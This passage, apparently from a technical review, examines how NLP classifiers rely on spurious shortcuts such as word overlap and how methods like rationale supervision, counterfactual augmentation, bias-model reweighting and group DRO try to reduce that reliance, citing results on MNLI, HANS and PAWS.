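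Joshi and colleagues also found that crowd workers took about 110 seconds to mark the evidence in a labelled review and 141 seconds to label a new one. On average, marking the evidence in 16 reviews, which takes half an hour, was about as useful as labelling 615 new ones, which takes 24 hours.

It would be surprising if 16 rationales in a training set of 1,000 reviews mattered that much, and another of their experiments suggests that chance played a part. Accuracy on Movies was 89.8% with no rationales for SST, 92.4% with rationales for a random 5% of it, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with all of them. If the rationales caused the gain, we would expect accuracy to rise more steadily with their number.

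### Checking with other attribution methods

If training makes a model rely on the marked words, attribution methods not used in the training should also show it. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this on BigBird models fine-tuned on SST, with 15 seeds per version. They measured agreement as the chance that a random marked word scores higher than a random unmarked one, so random scores would give 50%.

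They trained the model to make its word-importance scores agree with the words people marked as evidence. They computed these scores using last-layer attention, gradient times input or attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. They also measured agreement using DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole network, but they never used it in training.

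Joint training minimises the usual weighted sum of the two losses. Constrained training minimises the task loss while keeping disagreement below a fixed bound, set close to the lowest level a model can reach when trained on the rationales alone. The table gives agreement on SST in per cent, then F1. The last column is the average of the published scores for Movies, Yelp, IMDb and Amazon.

| Training | Agreement: attention | Agreement: rollout | Agreement: gradient times input | Agreement: DecompX | F1: SST | F1: four OOD sets |
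|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Joint, attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Joint, gradient times input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Constrained, attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
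| Constrained, gradient times input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

Joint training on attention more than doubled the agreement of the last layer's attention but left the other three measures almost unchanged. Agreement under a further method, ALTI, rose slightly, from 59.0% to 64.5%. Agreement changed only in the last layer. As with AGM, last-layer scores don't measure what earlier layers do, so the model can attend to the marked positions in its last layer and still use whatever it used before. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the explanation loss.

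With rollout or gradient times input, joint training barely changed even the agreement it was meant to improve. Only constrained training with these two methods raised every measure of agreement, but those models did worse on SST and all four OOD sets.

The constraint is extreme and lowered even in-distribution performance by about three points, so a milder increase in reliance might still help. But Ferreira and colleagues also compared individual models and found no correlation between agreement and OOD performance, which makes this less likely.

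The gain from joint training on attention is therefore hard to attribute to the marked words. It is also small, averaging about 0.9 points. In four unpaired *t*-tests on the published figures, only the gain on Yelp is significant at the 5% level (*t* ≈ 2.4). Part of the average gain comes from having fewer bad runs. On Movies, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points.

### Random words as a placebo

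Herrewijnen and colleagues trained BERT and DeBERTa to direct their last-layer attention either to the human rationale or to the same number of random words, taken from outside the rationale where possible. The earlier studies lacked this random-word control. The experiments used film reviews, hate speech and comments for or against a topic, with training sets ranging from 100 examples to the full dataset and three seeds each.

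The random words often worked as well as the human rationales. With 500 IMDb reviews and Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of disagreement, BERT's F1 rose from 0.74 to 0.92 with either one. On Yelp, it rose from 0.53 to 0.80 with human rationales and to 0.78 with random words.

These very large gains may be overstated. The baseline's scores on IMDb varied by 0.16 between seeds, so at least one run probably failed. The baseline's selected learning rate was also the highest allowed in the search, which may have made its training unstable.

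Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that matching the attention to any target prevents overfitting by adding noise to the training. They tested this by shuffling the labels, so that a model could only memorize individual examples. BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps without the attention-matching term, but the models trained with it did not overfit. The curves for human and random targets were very similar.

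They also computed SHAP values, which estimate a word's contribution from how the model's output changes when different words are hidden. For BERT trained on all of SST, training with human rationales raised the agreement of the attention weights from 0.49 to 0.83, while that of the SHAP values fell from 0.64 to 0.61. Like Ferreira and colleagues, they found that the training mostly changed the attributions it targeted.

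Human rationales did have an advantage when the data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 IMDb reviews and changed the punctuation in some, ending sentences with exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They then tested BERT on reviews with the punctuation reversed and on unmodified reviews. The table shows F1 as a percentage, with mean squared error as the measure of disagreement.

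| Training | 25% of reviews changed: reversed | 25%: unmodified | 50%: reversed | 50%: unmodified | 75%: reversed | 75%: unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 7 | 89 | 0 | 83 | 0 | 55 |
| Random words | 9 | 86 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 57 |
| Human rationales | 27 | 90 | 7 | 86 | 1 | 83 |

The random targets also excluded the planted punctuation, so the difference between the last two rows must come from which other words the training favoured. With 75% of the reviews changed, human rationales raised F1 on unmodified reviews from 55 to 83, so the model had evidently learned more about the actual opinions. But when the punctuation indicated the wrong label, the model still predicted that label almost every time. A larger λ reduced this reliance on the punctuation.

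This reliance limits how well a model can be expected to do on the non-entailment half of HANS, where the cue always points to the wrong label. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The published standard deviation for BERT on unmodified reviews is zero in every row, which is implausible for three seeds. DeBERTa relied less on the punctuation to begin with, and training it with human rationales had no consistent advantage over training it with random words.

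### Reasons for the mixed results

The studies' results probably differ partly by chance. Joshi and colleagues used three seeds and Ferreira and colleagues used fifteen, but both used the same type of model, the same training reviews and the same measure of disagreement with the human rationales. On Movies, training on attention gained 6.3 points with three seeds and 2.1 with fifteen, while training on gradient times input gained 5.7 and 0.1. The first study reports accuracy and the second F1, which should make little difference here. On Yelp, the models trained with rationales scored about the same in both studies, but the baseline scored 2.3 points lower in the study with three seeds.

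The effect of this training also depends on the task and the model. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four models with and without attention supervision on 14 versions of six datasets. Average F1 improved in 27 of the 56 combinations, about what you would expect if the supervision had no effect. The improvement was consistent across the three seeds in roughly ten of them.

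The best result was for BERT at recognising arguments. Rationales improved its F1 by 14% on new topics but by only 1% on topics seen in training. One would hope for a benefit on new topics, because a model that relies on topical words would do badly there. But ModernBERT improved only slightly on familiar topics, and the two GPT-style models didn't improve on new or familiar ones.

In sentiment classification, the marked words often determine the label by themselves, but in NLI the evidence usually lies in a relation between the sentences. If the premise is "The doctor paid the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the doctor", a person would probably mark "doctor", "paid" and "actor" in both. A model following word overlap relies on these same words, so it could agree perfectly with the person's marking and still wrongly answer "entailment". None of the four studies since 2022 tests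 on HANS or PAWS, so this remains a prediction.

It is unclear what makes some rationales more useful for training than others. Kamp and colleagues measured sufficiency, which is the model's probability for the correct label given the full text minus its probability given only the marked words. A value near zero means that the marked words are enough. Across datasets, sufficiency did not reliably predict how much the training helped. The strongest correlation was −0.49, for BERT, which is far from significant with six datasets.

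For hate speech, Kamp and colleagues compared the words marked by any annotator with those marked by all of them. The larger set mostly helped more, so requiring every annotator to agree may leave out useful evidence. The share of marked words also differs greatly between datasets. Rationales cover about 46% of the words in SST but only 6% in the IMDb reviews, so a model's agreement with an SST rationale rules out reliance on a much smaller share of the words.

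Whether a method trains attention or gradients does not explain the results well. Last-layer attention is the easiest to match to the marked words without changing which words the model relies on, yet training it gave the largest OOD gains for sentiment in both studies that compared attention with gradients. Gradient times input did better on NLI in *ER-TEST*. If greater reliance on the marked words caused the gains, the methods that change reliance most should help most, but they did the most harm in the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues.

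The weight λ is another source of differences, because the effect of a given value depends on how disagreement is measured. Herrewijnen and colleagues compared an untrained BERT's attention with the IMDb rationales and found a mean squared error of 0.0000008 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.084. An untrained model's task loss with two labels is about 0.69, so with λ = 1 the mean squared error would have practically no effect on training, while the divergence would have a noticeable one. They therefore rescaled each term to the size of the task loss before tuning λ. Kamp and colleagues simply added the two losses.

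The way training measures disagreement between the model and the words people mark can determine whether a bias grows or shrinks. Joshi and colleagues trained a hate-speech classifier to treat the names of social groups as unimportant and every other word as evidence. For each group, they measured the gap between the false-alarm rate on posts that mention the group and the overall rate, then added up these gaps. One measure of disagreement, order loss, cut the total from 1.11 to 0.56 on in-distribution data, while the four others raised it to between 1.39 and 2.18. The same pattern held on two out-of-distribution datasets.

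### Explanations in sentences

A written explanation can describe relations that marked words cannot, such as how a passive verb reverses who did what to whom. In *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhou and Tan (2021) therefore wrote explanations for the HANS templates. For the premise "The psychologist by the programmers saw the essayist" and the hypothesis "The psychologist saw the essayist", the explanation is that the psychologist by the programmers is still the psychologist.

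One BERT-based model learned to write an explanation, and a second learned to predict the label from the sentence pair and that explanation, using 1 to 16 training examples per template. A classifier trained on labels alone, without explanations, did better in every condition, whether the test templates and words were familiar or new.

The written explanations were often wrong. When the test sentences contained new words, 99% of the explanations mentioned a person or place that was in neither sentence. Training on e-SNLI first reduced this to around 60%. Accuracy rose sharply when the classifier received the correct explanations instead, but these partly reveal the answer, because the phrase "we do not know" occurs only in explanations of non-entailment.

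A model can also give the label first and the explanation afterwards, so that a bad explanation can't mislead the prediction. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained T5-Large and OLMo-7B this way and tested them on 19 out-of-distribution datasets, including HANS. Models trained on at most 128 examples per label did about as well as those trained on the full data. The choice of training dataset mattered more than the method of selecting examples from it, and fact-checking data gave better average results than e-SNLI.

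All the models in these comparisons learned to write explanations, so the results don't show whether explanations make a model more robust. The most relevant evidence Yang and colleagues cite is from Alexis Ross and colleagues (2022), who found that training with explanations reduced reliance on spurious cues when the training set was small. Kamp and colleagues describe those effects as specific to the task and the model.

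## Changing the training examples

A developer can also make a shortcut less useful by changing the training data. They can add examples in which the cue is present but its usual label is wrong, or rewrite existing examples until the cue is equally common with every label. The loss function stays the same, but a model that follows the cue now makes more errors on the training set, so standard fine-tuning pushes it towards a different rule.

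In MNLI, 89% of the pairs with full word overlap are entailments. The table shows how three sets of added pairs change that share, counting every added pair as a full-overlap pair.

| Training data | Overlap pairs, entailment | Overlap pairs, non-entailment | Share of entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| MNLI and 405 counterexamples | 2,158 | 666 | 76% |
| MNLI and 1,215 counterexamples | 2,158 | 1,476 | 59% |
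| MNLI and 30,000 HANS-like pairs | 17,158 | 15,261 | 53% |

A few hundred pairs make a difference because full overlap is so rare in MNLI.

### Adding HANS-like pairs

McCoy and colleagues used the HANS templates to generate 30,000 pairs that are not in HANS, and added them to the MNLI training set, making it about 8% larger. BERT then scored 100% in all six cells of HANS. Its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% without the added pairs, a difference well within the variation between seeds. The DA model's MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. This model ignores word order, so it could not fit added pairs that had the same words but opposite labels.

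BERT's perfect score may only mean that it memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each one, they left six of the 30 subcases out of the added pairs and tested the model on those six. The table shows some of BERT's results in per cent.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Trained on MNLI | HANS-like pairs added, except this subcase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
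| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | Non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | Non-entailment | 8 | 84 |
| Certainly the lawyers resigned. | The lawyers resigned. | Entailment | 100 | 96 |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | Non-entailment | 50 | 100 |
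| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. | The banker ran. | Entailment | 100 | 3 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | Non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | Entailment | 100 | 0 |

The adverbs are the best evidence of transfer. BERT did well on both "probably" and "certainly" without added training pairs for either, so it must have used the adverbs' meaning. The 100% for "unless" is much weaker evidence, because the same model also rejected nearly all the "because" pairs. It had apparently learned to answer "non-entailment" for any clause of this type.

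The last row shows a new error. When McCoy and colleagues left out the entailed passives, the training data still contained many passives that were not entailments. With this added data, BERT probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, rejecting every pair with a passive premise.

Across all 30 subcases, average accuracy on subcases left out of training rose from 12% to 56% for non-entailments and fell from 98% to 73% for entailments. The gain is larger than the loss, so BERT learned something general, but part of the gain comes from predicting "non-entailment" more often.

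McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on another research group's sentences, which compare people or animals, as in "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Adding all the HANS-like pairs to the training data raised accuracy on the non-entailments from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues think this is because most HANS sentences are short.

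### Swapping subjects and objects

Min and colleagues made their counterexamples from MNLI's own sentences. In the most successful version, a program used an MNLI hypothesis, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", as a new premise. It then swapped the subject and object to make the new hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled the pair non-entailment. This method needs no existing labelled pairs, so the sentences could come from any text. Some labels are doubtful, since if a buyer met a seller, the seller presumably also met the buyer, but the noise did not lower MNLI accuracy.

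The table gives BERT's average accuracy in per cent, over 100 runs without added pairs and 15 runs for each other row.

| Added pairs | MNLI | Entailment: lexical | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: lexical | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 28 | 5 | 13 |
| 101 | 84 | 93 | 99 | 98 | 46 | 9 | 17 |
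| 405 | 84 | 77 | 84 | 97 | 71 | 25 | 23 |
| 1,215 | 84 | 77 | 85 | 97 | 73 | 23 | 18 |

For lexical overlap, average accuracy across the two labels rose from 62% to 75%, so BERT got better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. For subsequences, the average rose only from 52% to 54%, and most of the apparent gain came from BERT answering "non-entailment" more often. Accuracy on entailed passives fell again, from 100% to 67%.

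As a control, Min and colleagues shuffled the words of both sentences and assigned random labels. This produced no significant improvement, so the extra training pairs have to be informative about syntax. Pairing the swapped hypothesis with the original MNLI premise also worked less well, scoring at most 44% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. This is probably because the original premise often contains different words from the hypothesis, so the new pair doesn't contradict the overlap rule.

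They preferred swapped pairs alone to a mixture of swapped and passive pairs, because the mixture gave lower accuracy on non-entailments. But with 405 added pairs, the mixture averaged 78% on lexical overlap pairs (64% on non-entailed and 92% on entailed), compared with 74% for swaps alone. Its total HANS score was also higher, at 65% compared with 63%. The mixture includes passives that are entailments, which probably kept BERT from labeling every reworded sentence a non-entailment. Counterexamples are therefore likely to work better when some pairs with the same construction and the opposite label are added too.

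### Edits that change the label

Counterfactually augmented data contains pairs of examples that differ as little as possible but have different labels. A crowd worker receives an example and edits it until another label is correct, and the developer trains on both versions. Any cue the worker leaves alone then occurs once with each label and stops being useful. (The counterfactual edits used for testing do the reverse, changing the cue and keeping the label.)

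Joshi and He (2021) point out in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that valid evidence can lose its usefulness in the same way. Suppose the premise describes a lady with two children who are eating pizza. A worker turns "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now occurs with both labels, so a simple classifier would give it no weight. The classifier would then miss the contradiction in "The three children near the lady are eating something".

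They proved a version of this for a linear model with several valid features and some spurious ones. If the edits change all the valid features, the model learns to ignore the spurious ones. If the edits change only some, the unchanged valid features look spurious too. Under their assumptions, training on the edited data works worse than training without edits when the changed features carry less than about 77% of the valid signal, measured by the squared size of their means.

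Joshi and He found a similar effect with RoBERTa. They sorted human edits of SNLI by type and trained the model on 1,400 examples at a time, half originals and half edited versions. The table gives average percentage accuracy over five seeds on test examples with different types of edit.

| Training examples | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number or quantity changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
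| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on inserted words lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases did less harm, probably because phrase replacement covers many kinds of change. When Joshi and He kept the training set the same size but included more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose.

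The results were better for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where training on examples with replaced words raised accuracy on all four other types of edit by 2 to 12 points. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples came from the edited data, so the ordinary questions may have kept the other evidence useful during training.

For NLI, the case for collecting counterfactually augmented data is weak. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that it helped no more than a similar amount of ordinary data and could make models less robust to challenge examples. Joshi and He found that crowdsourced edits strengthened the word-overlap and negation biases. Workers can change a label quickly by inserting "not", which makes negation more predictive of the label.

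More varied rewrites may work better than minimal edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely. Sentiment classifiers trained on these rewrites beat those trained on crowdsourced edits on most out-of-distribution test sets, but not on test reviews that people had edited.

### Training data written by a model

A language model trained on biased data may reproduce the bias in the examples it writes. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MNLI and used it to generate 1.8 million new pairs. Full word overlap was more than twice as common in these pairs as in MNLI. Among the pairs with full overlap, 91.7% were entailments, compared with 89.9% in MNLI, so overlap was only a slightly more reliable cue for entailment.

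The researchers then took classifiers based on the same Llama model and trained them further on up to 73,080 generated pairs. The classifiers had six starting points, ranging from no earlier training on MNLI to training on 391,722 MNLI pairs. The researchers expected MNLI accuracy to rise and HANS accuracy to fall, but this clearly happened only with the classifier that started from 20,000 MNLI pairs. In most settings, though, additional MNLI pairs helped HANS accuracy more, or harmed it less, than generated pairs did.

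They also selected generated pairs so that every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS then fell towards zero. Ordinary generated data evidently doesn't have such an extreme effect, but it still doesn't remove the shortcut, because the procedure doesn't favour counterexamples.

### Removing one of several shortcuts in a linear model

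Removing one cue can make a model worse on some examples if it also relies on other cues. *Peel, Don't Whack* derives a rule for this in a linear model. The model has a core feature, the evidence the task is about, and several shortcuts that are independent of one another once the label is known. A feature that is right with probability *u* has log-odds ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)). With unlimited training data, logistic regression adds the log-odds of every feature that points to the correct label and subtracts those of every feature that points to the wrong one. The answer is right if the total, called the margin, is above zero.

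Suppose the core feature is right 85% of the time and the two shortcuts 90% and 80%. Their log-odds are 1.735, 2.197 and 1.386. If the first shortcut misleads and the second helps, the margin is

1.735 − 2.197 + 1.386 = 0.924,

and the answer is right. Now a developer rewrites every training example so that the second shortcut occurs equally often with both labels. Its weight drops to zero, the margin becomes 1.735 − 2.197 = −0.462, and the answer is wrong. The second shortcut had been compensating for the first.

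The table gives the margin in all four cases where the core feature is right.

| Case | No rewriting | Second shortcut removed | First shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts help | 5.318 | 3.932 | 3.121 |
| First misleads, second helps | 0.924 | −0.462 | 3.121 |
| First helps, second misleads | 2.546 | 3.932 | 0.349 |
| Both mislead | −1.848 | −0.462 | 0.349 |

Removing the second shortcut raises the lowest margin from −1.848 to −0.462, but the answer in that case is still wrong. Removing the first shortcut instead makes all four answers right. In general, the model is right in every such case if the core feature's log-odds exceed the combined log-odds of the remaining shortcuts, so it makes sense to remove the strongest shortcut first.

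Choosing by in-distribution accuracy would lead to the opposite choice. Without rewriting, the model effectively follows the majority of the three features and is right 94.1% of the time. When the second shortcut is removed, the model follows the first and is right 90% of the time. When the first is removed, it follows the core feature and is right 85% of the time.

The paper also found this trade-off in image classifiers. In bird photographs with a misleading watermark, randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5%. It raised worst-group accuracy, for photographs where both the background and the watermark mislead, from 66.5% to 93.4%.

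### Rewrites that silently change the label

A rewrite can also remove the evidence for the label. For example, the hypothesis "The man is not eating" contradicts the premise "A man is eating lunch". A program meant to remove the negation might change the hypothesis to "The man is resting", which makes the pair neutral. If the checking step misses this, the pair goes into training still labeled as a contradiction, and the core feature looks less reliable than it is.

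In the linear model, the damage is easy to calculate. Suppose the developer has removed the first shortcut, and 10% of the rewrites reverse the core feature but keep the old label. The core feature is then right in 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78% of the training examples. The remaining shortcut is right in 80%, so it outweighs the core feature, and the model fails whenever the shortcut misleads. The limit is

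(0.85 − 0.80) / (2 × 0.85 − 1) ≈ 7%

of the rewrites. With both shortcuts removed, it rises to 50%.

Bad rewrites can harm a linear model far more if the core feature and the remaining shortcuts always predict the correct label in the original data. In one simulation, a single bad rewrite among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the model had fitted it. A strong enough penalty on large weights prevented this, and so would one genuine example in which the remaining shortcuts predict the wrong label. Real NLI data contains such examples, so the simulation doesn't show that BERT would fail this way, but it is a reason to check rewrites carefully.

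### Twelve kinds of rewrite on MNLI

The paper's main language experiment used BERT. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote MNLI pairs under 12 instructions, such as increasing or decreasing word overlap, adding or removing negation, lengthening the hypothesis and changing names. Qwen received each pair's correct label and had to preserve it, and a separate NLI model filtered the results. A BERT model that had already been fine-tuned was then trained further, either on all 12 kinds of rewrite equally or on a selection. The table shows accuracy in per cent over three seeds.

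| Training | MNLI | HANS, total | HANS, non-entailment half | HANS, lowest cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 84.6 | 59.0 ± 1.2 | 20.0 | 5.8 |
| All 12 kinds, 4,000 steps | 84.6 | 59.4 ± 0.5 | 20.1 | 5.7 |
| All 12 kinds, 12,000 steps | 84.5 | 64.7 ± 1.3 | 31.7 | 9.5 |
| Kinds that change BERT's output most | 84.5 | 62.4 ± 1.8 | 27.3 | 9.7 |
| Kinds chosen by a trained adversary | 84.8 | 62.3 ± 0.4 | 27.7 | 8.3 |
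| Rewrites based on BERT's mistakes | 84.5 | 62.8 ± 0.7 | 26.9 | 7.1 |

Selecting rewrites did not help. The differences between the last four rows are small given only three seeds, and using all the rewrites is simpler. A second version of uniform training, which also penalised the model for changing its output after a rewrite, scored 63.3%.

The gain over standard fine-tuning is harder to interpret. With 4,000 steps of uniform training there was almost no gain, and the comparison doesn't include a BERT trained for 12,000 more steps on ordinary MNLI pairs. Longer training alone can raise HANS scores, so the rewrites may account for only part of the 5.7-point gain.

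At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were non-entailments with full word overlap, the kind of pair HANS tests. Such pairs could still have contributed, because Qwen generated 1.3 million rewrites before filtering, and even 0.1% of those would be about five times the 261 counterexamples in MNLI. But accuracy in the lowest HANS cell stayed below 10%, so the model still relied heavily on at least one of the heuristics.

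Two results from BERT resemble what the linear theory predicts, but they don't confirm it. HANS accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.6% after the adversary's first choice of rewrites, and recovered only as training covered more kinds. The paper's explanation is that removing one shortcut strengthened another, but the fall is small given only three seeds. The adversary also started with longer hypotheses in every run, and this was the kind of rewrite whose label a second NLI model most often disagreed with. An adversary that selects for large changes in the output will favour rewrites that change the right answer.

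The method based on BERT's mistakes did not identify word overlap as a possible cue. It compared word frequencies within sentences and used a language model to describe differences between groups of pairs, but neither step captured the relation between premise and hypothesis. Min and colleagues raised total HANS accuracy from 57% to 63% with only 405 swapped pairs, but they already knew which shortcut they wanted to remove.

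## Reweighting examples and training against a bias model

A developer who knows about a shortcut can also reweight the training examples without changing them. In MNLI, the overlap rule already predicts the right label for an entailed pair with full word overlap, so a model learns little from that pair beyond the rule. Non-entailed pairs with full overlap contradict the rule, so giving them more weight should work much like adding more of them.

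Some of these methods need a bias model, a deliberately weak model that captures the shortcut. Others need the examples sorted into groups, usually one for each combination of label and cue.

| Method | Change to training | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | The main model learns what a bias model fails to predict | A bias model, and so a good guess about the shortcut |
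| Confidence regularisation | Examples that the bias model predicts well get less certain targets | A bias model |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) | Training minimises the loss on the worst group | A group label for every training example |
| Just Train Twice | Examples that a first model got wrong count several times | Group labels for a small validation set |
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | A second stage refits only the last layer | A small training set with groups of equal size |
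| Linear concept erasure (LEACE) | A formula removes the cue from the model's internal representations | A cue label for each example used to fit the formula |

### Product of experts

Suppose a bias model that sees only word overlap gives a pair a 0.9 probability of entailment, and the main model, which reads both sentences, gives it 0.6. With only two labels, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, would multiply the probabilities for each label and rescale them to sum to 1:

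(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.931.

Training computes the loss from this product but updates only the main model. The table also shows how strongly the example pushes the main model's entailment score up or down. With cross-entropy loss, this is the gap between the predicted probability of entailment and the correct value.

| Correct label | Loss, main model alone | Loss, product | Push, main model alone | Push, product |
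|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.40 up | 0.07 up |
| Non-entailment | 0.92 | 2.67 | 0.60 down | 0.93 down |

The exception's gradient is now about 13 times as large as the typical pair's, instead of 1.5 times. If 90% of such pairs are entailments and the main model can't tell which ones, ordinary training moves its probability of entailment to 0.9. When the main model is trained in the product, its probability settles at 0.5, because the bias model's 0.9 already matches the data. Learning the cue therefore doesn't reduce the loss, and the developer uses the main model alone at test time.

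The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Let *b* be the cue, *r* everything else in the example and *c* the label. Then

*p*(*c* | *b*, *r*) ∝ *p*(*c* | *r*) × *p*(*b* | *c*, *r*).

If *b* and *r* are independent once the label is known, the last factor is *p*(*b* | *c*), which is proportional to *p*(*c* | *b*)/*p*(*c*). MNLI's labels are about equally common, so *p*(*c*) drops out:

*p*(*c* | *b*, *r*) ∝ *p*(*c* | *r*) × *p*(*c* | *b*).

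The bias model supplies *p*(*c* | *b*), which leaves *p*(*c* | *r*), the judgement without the cue, for the main model.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, reached the same formula by adding the two models' scores before turning them into probabilities. They point out that an example has no effect on the main model if the bias model is certain and right, and that training on it is the same as usual if the bias model gives every label the same probability.

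The independence assumption often fails. Clark and colleagues added an artificial cue to MNLI that was reliable in 80% of the examples and random in the rest, with a marker showing which was which. Where the cue was random, the main model learned to cancel out the bias model's prediction. It gave the label suggested by the cue an average probability of 22.5%, when ignoring the cue would give about 33%. In a variant called learned-mixin, the main model learns how much weight to give the bias model on each example. This raised accuracy on a test set with a random cue from 71.9% to 75.8%, compared with 78.9% for a model trained without a useful cue.

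On HANS, however, the simplest method, reweighting, did best. Clark and colleagues built a bias model from five measures of word overlap and weighted each example by 1 minus the probability that this model assigned to the correct label. This raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 69.2%, compared with 67.9% for product of experts and 64.0% for learned-mixin. Results varied widely between runs, so the ranking may be due to chance. Reweighting had little effect when they tested a cue that ruled out one of the three labels without identifying the right one. The bias model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal.

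### Choosing the bias model

He et al. compared three bias models for BERT. The table shows accuracy on MNLI in per cent and F1 for non-entailment on HANS. Always answering "non-entailment" would give an F1 of 66.7.

| Bias model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Hypothesis only | 84.3 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Words of both sentences, without their order | 82.1 | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
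| Overlap, negation and length | 81.7 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

The bias model designed for word overlap worked best on subsequences and constituents, but it lowered the MNLI score by 2.8 points. The hypothesis-only model gave the best result on lexical overlap, even though it can't measure overlap. Part of the improvement may come from longer training, since BERT trained for eight epochs with a bias model and four without. The reported scores also omit the spread between seeds, which is very large for lexical overlap.

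Deleting every example that the bias model classifies correctly works much worse. With the overlap-based bias model, BERT's MNLI accuracy fell to 51.7%, and it predicted "non-entailment" for nearly every HANS example. It had learned the opposite shortcut, because most of the remaining pairs with high overlap were not entailments.

### Keeping in-distribution accuracy

Product of experts lowers MNLI accuracy because the examples that the bias model predicts well have little effect on training. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, found that most of the drop came from such examples. Putting the bias model back at test time restored the MNLI score, but made the HANS score poor again.

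Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps these examples but makes their targets less certain. It first trains an ordinary BERT, then flattens that model's probabilities with the formula that Du and colleagues later adopted, where *b* is now the bias model's probability for the correct label. For the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 from the earlier example, a *b* of 0.9 gives targets of about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.28. A second BERT is then trained on these targets. The correct label still has the highest target, so the model can still learn the task from the example, but training no longer pushes it towards high confidence there.

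Over five runs, confidence regularisation raised HANS accuracy from 61.1 ± 1.1% to 69.1 ± 1.2%, and MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The HANS gain is far too large to be seed variation. However, training on the first BERT's unflattened probabilities gave 64.4% on HANS, so about 40% of the gain didn't depend on the bias model. Product of experts reached almost the same HANS score, 69.2 ± 2.6%, but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set.

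The method did less well on paraphrases, as the accuracies of models trained on QQP show.

| Training | QQP: paraphrases | QQP: others | PAWS: paraphrases | PAWS: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Product of experts raises the average of the two PAWS accuracies from 53% to 60%, but confidence regularisation raises it only to 55%, and both methods miss more of the ordinary paraphrases in QQP. Utama and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Their bias model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of QQP examples, compared with 12% in MNLI, so most QQP targets were close to uniform and the model learned little from them.

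### Protecting the worst group

Group DRO replaces the average loss with the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

loss = max over groups *g* of (1/*n*_*g*) × Σ loss on the examples in *g*,

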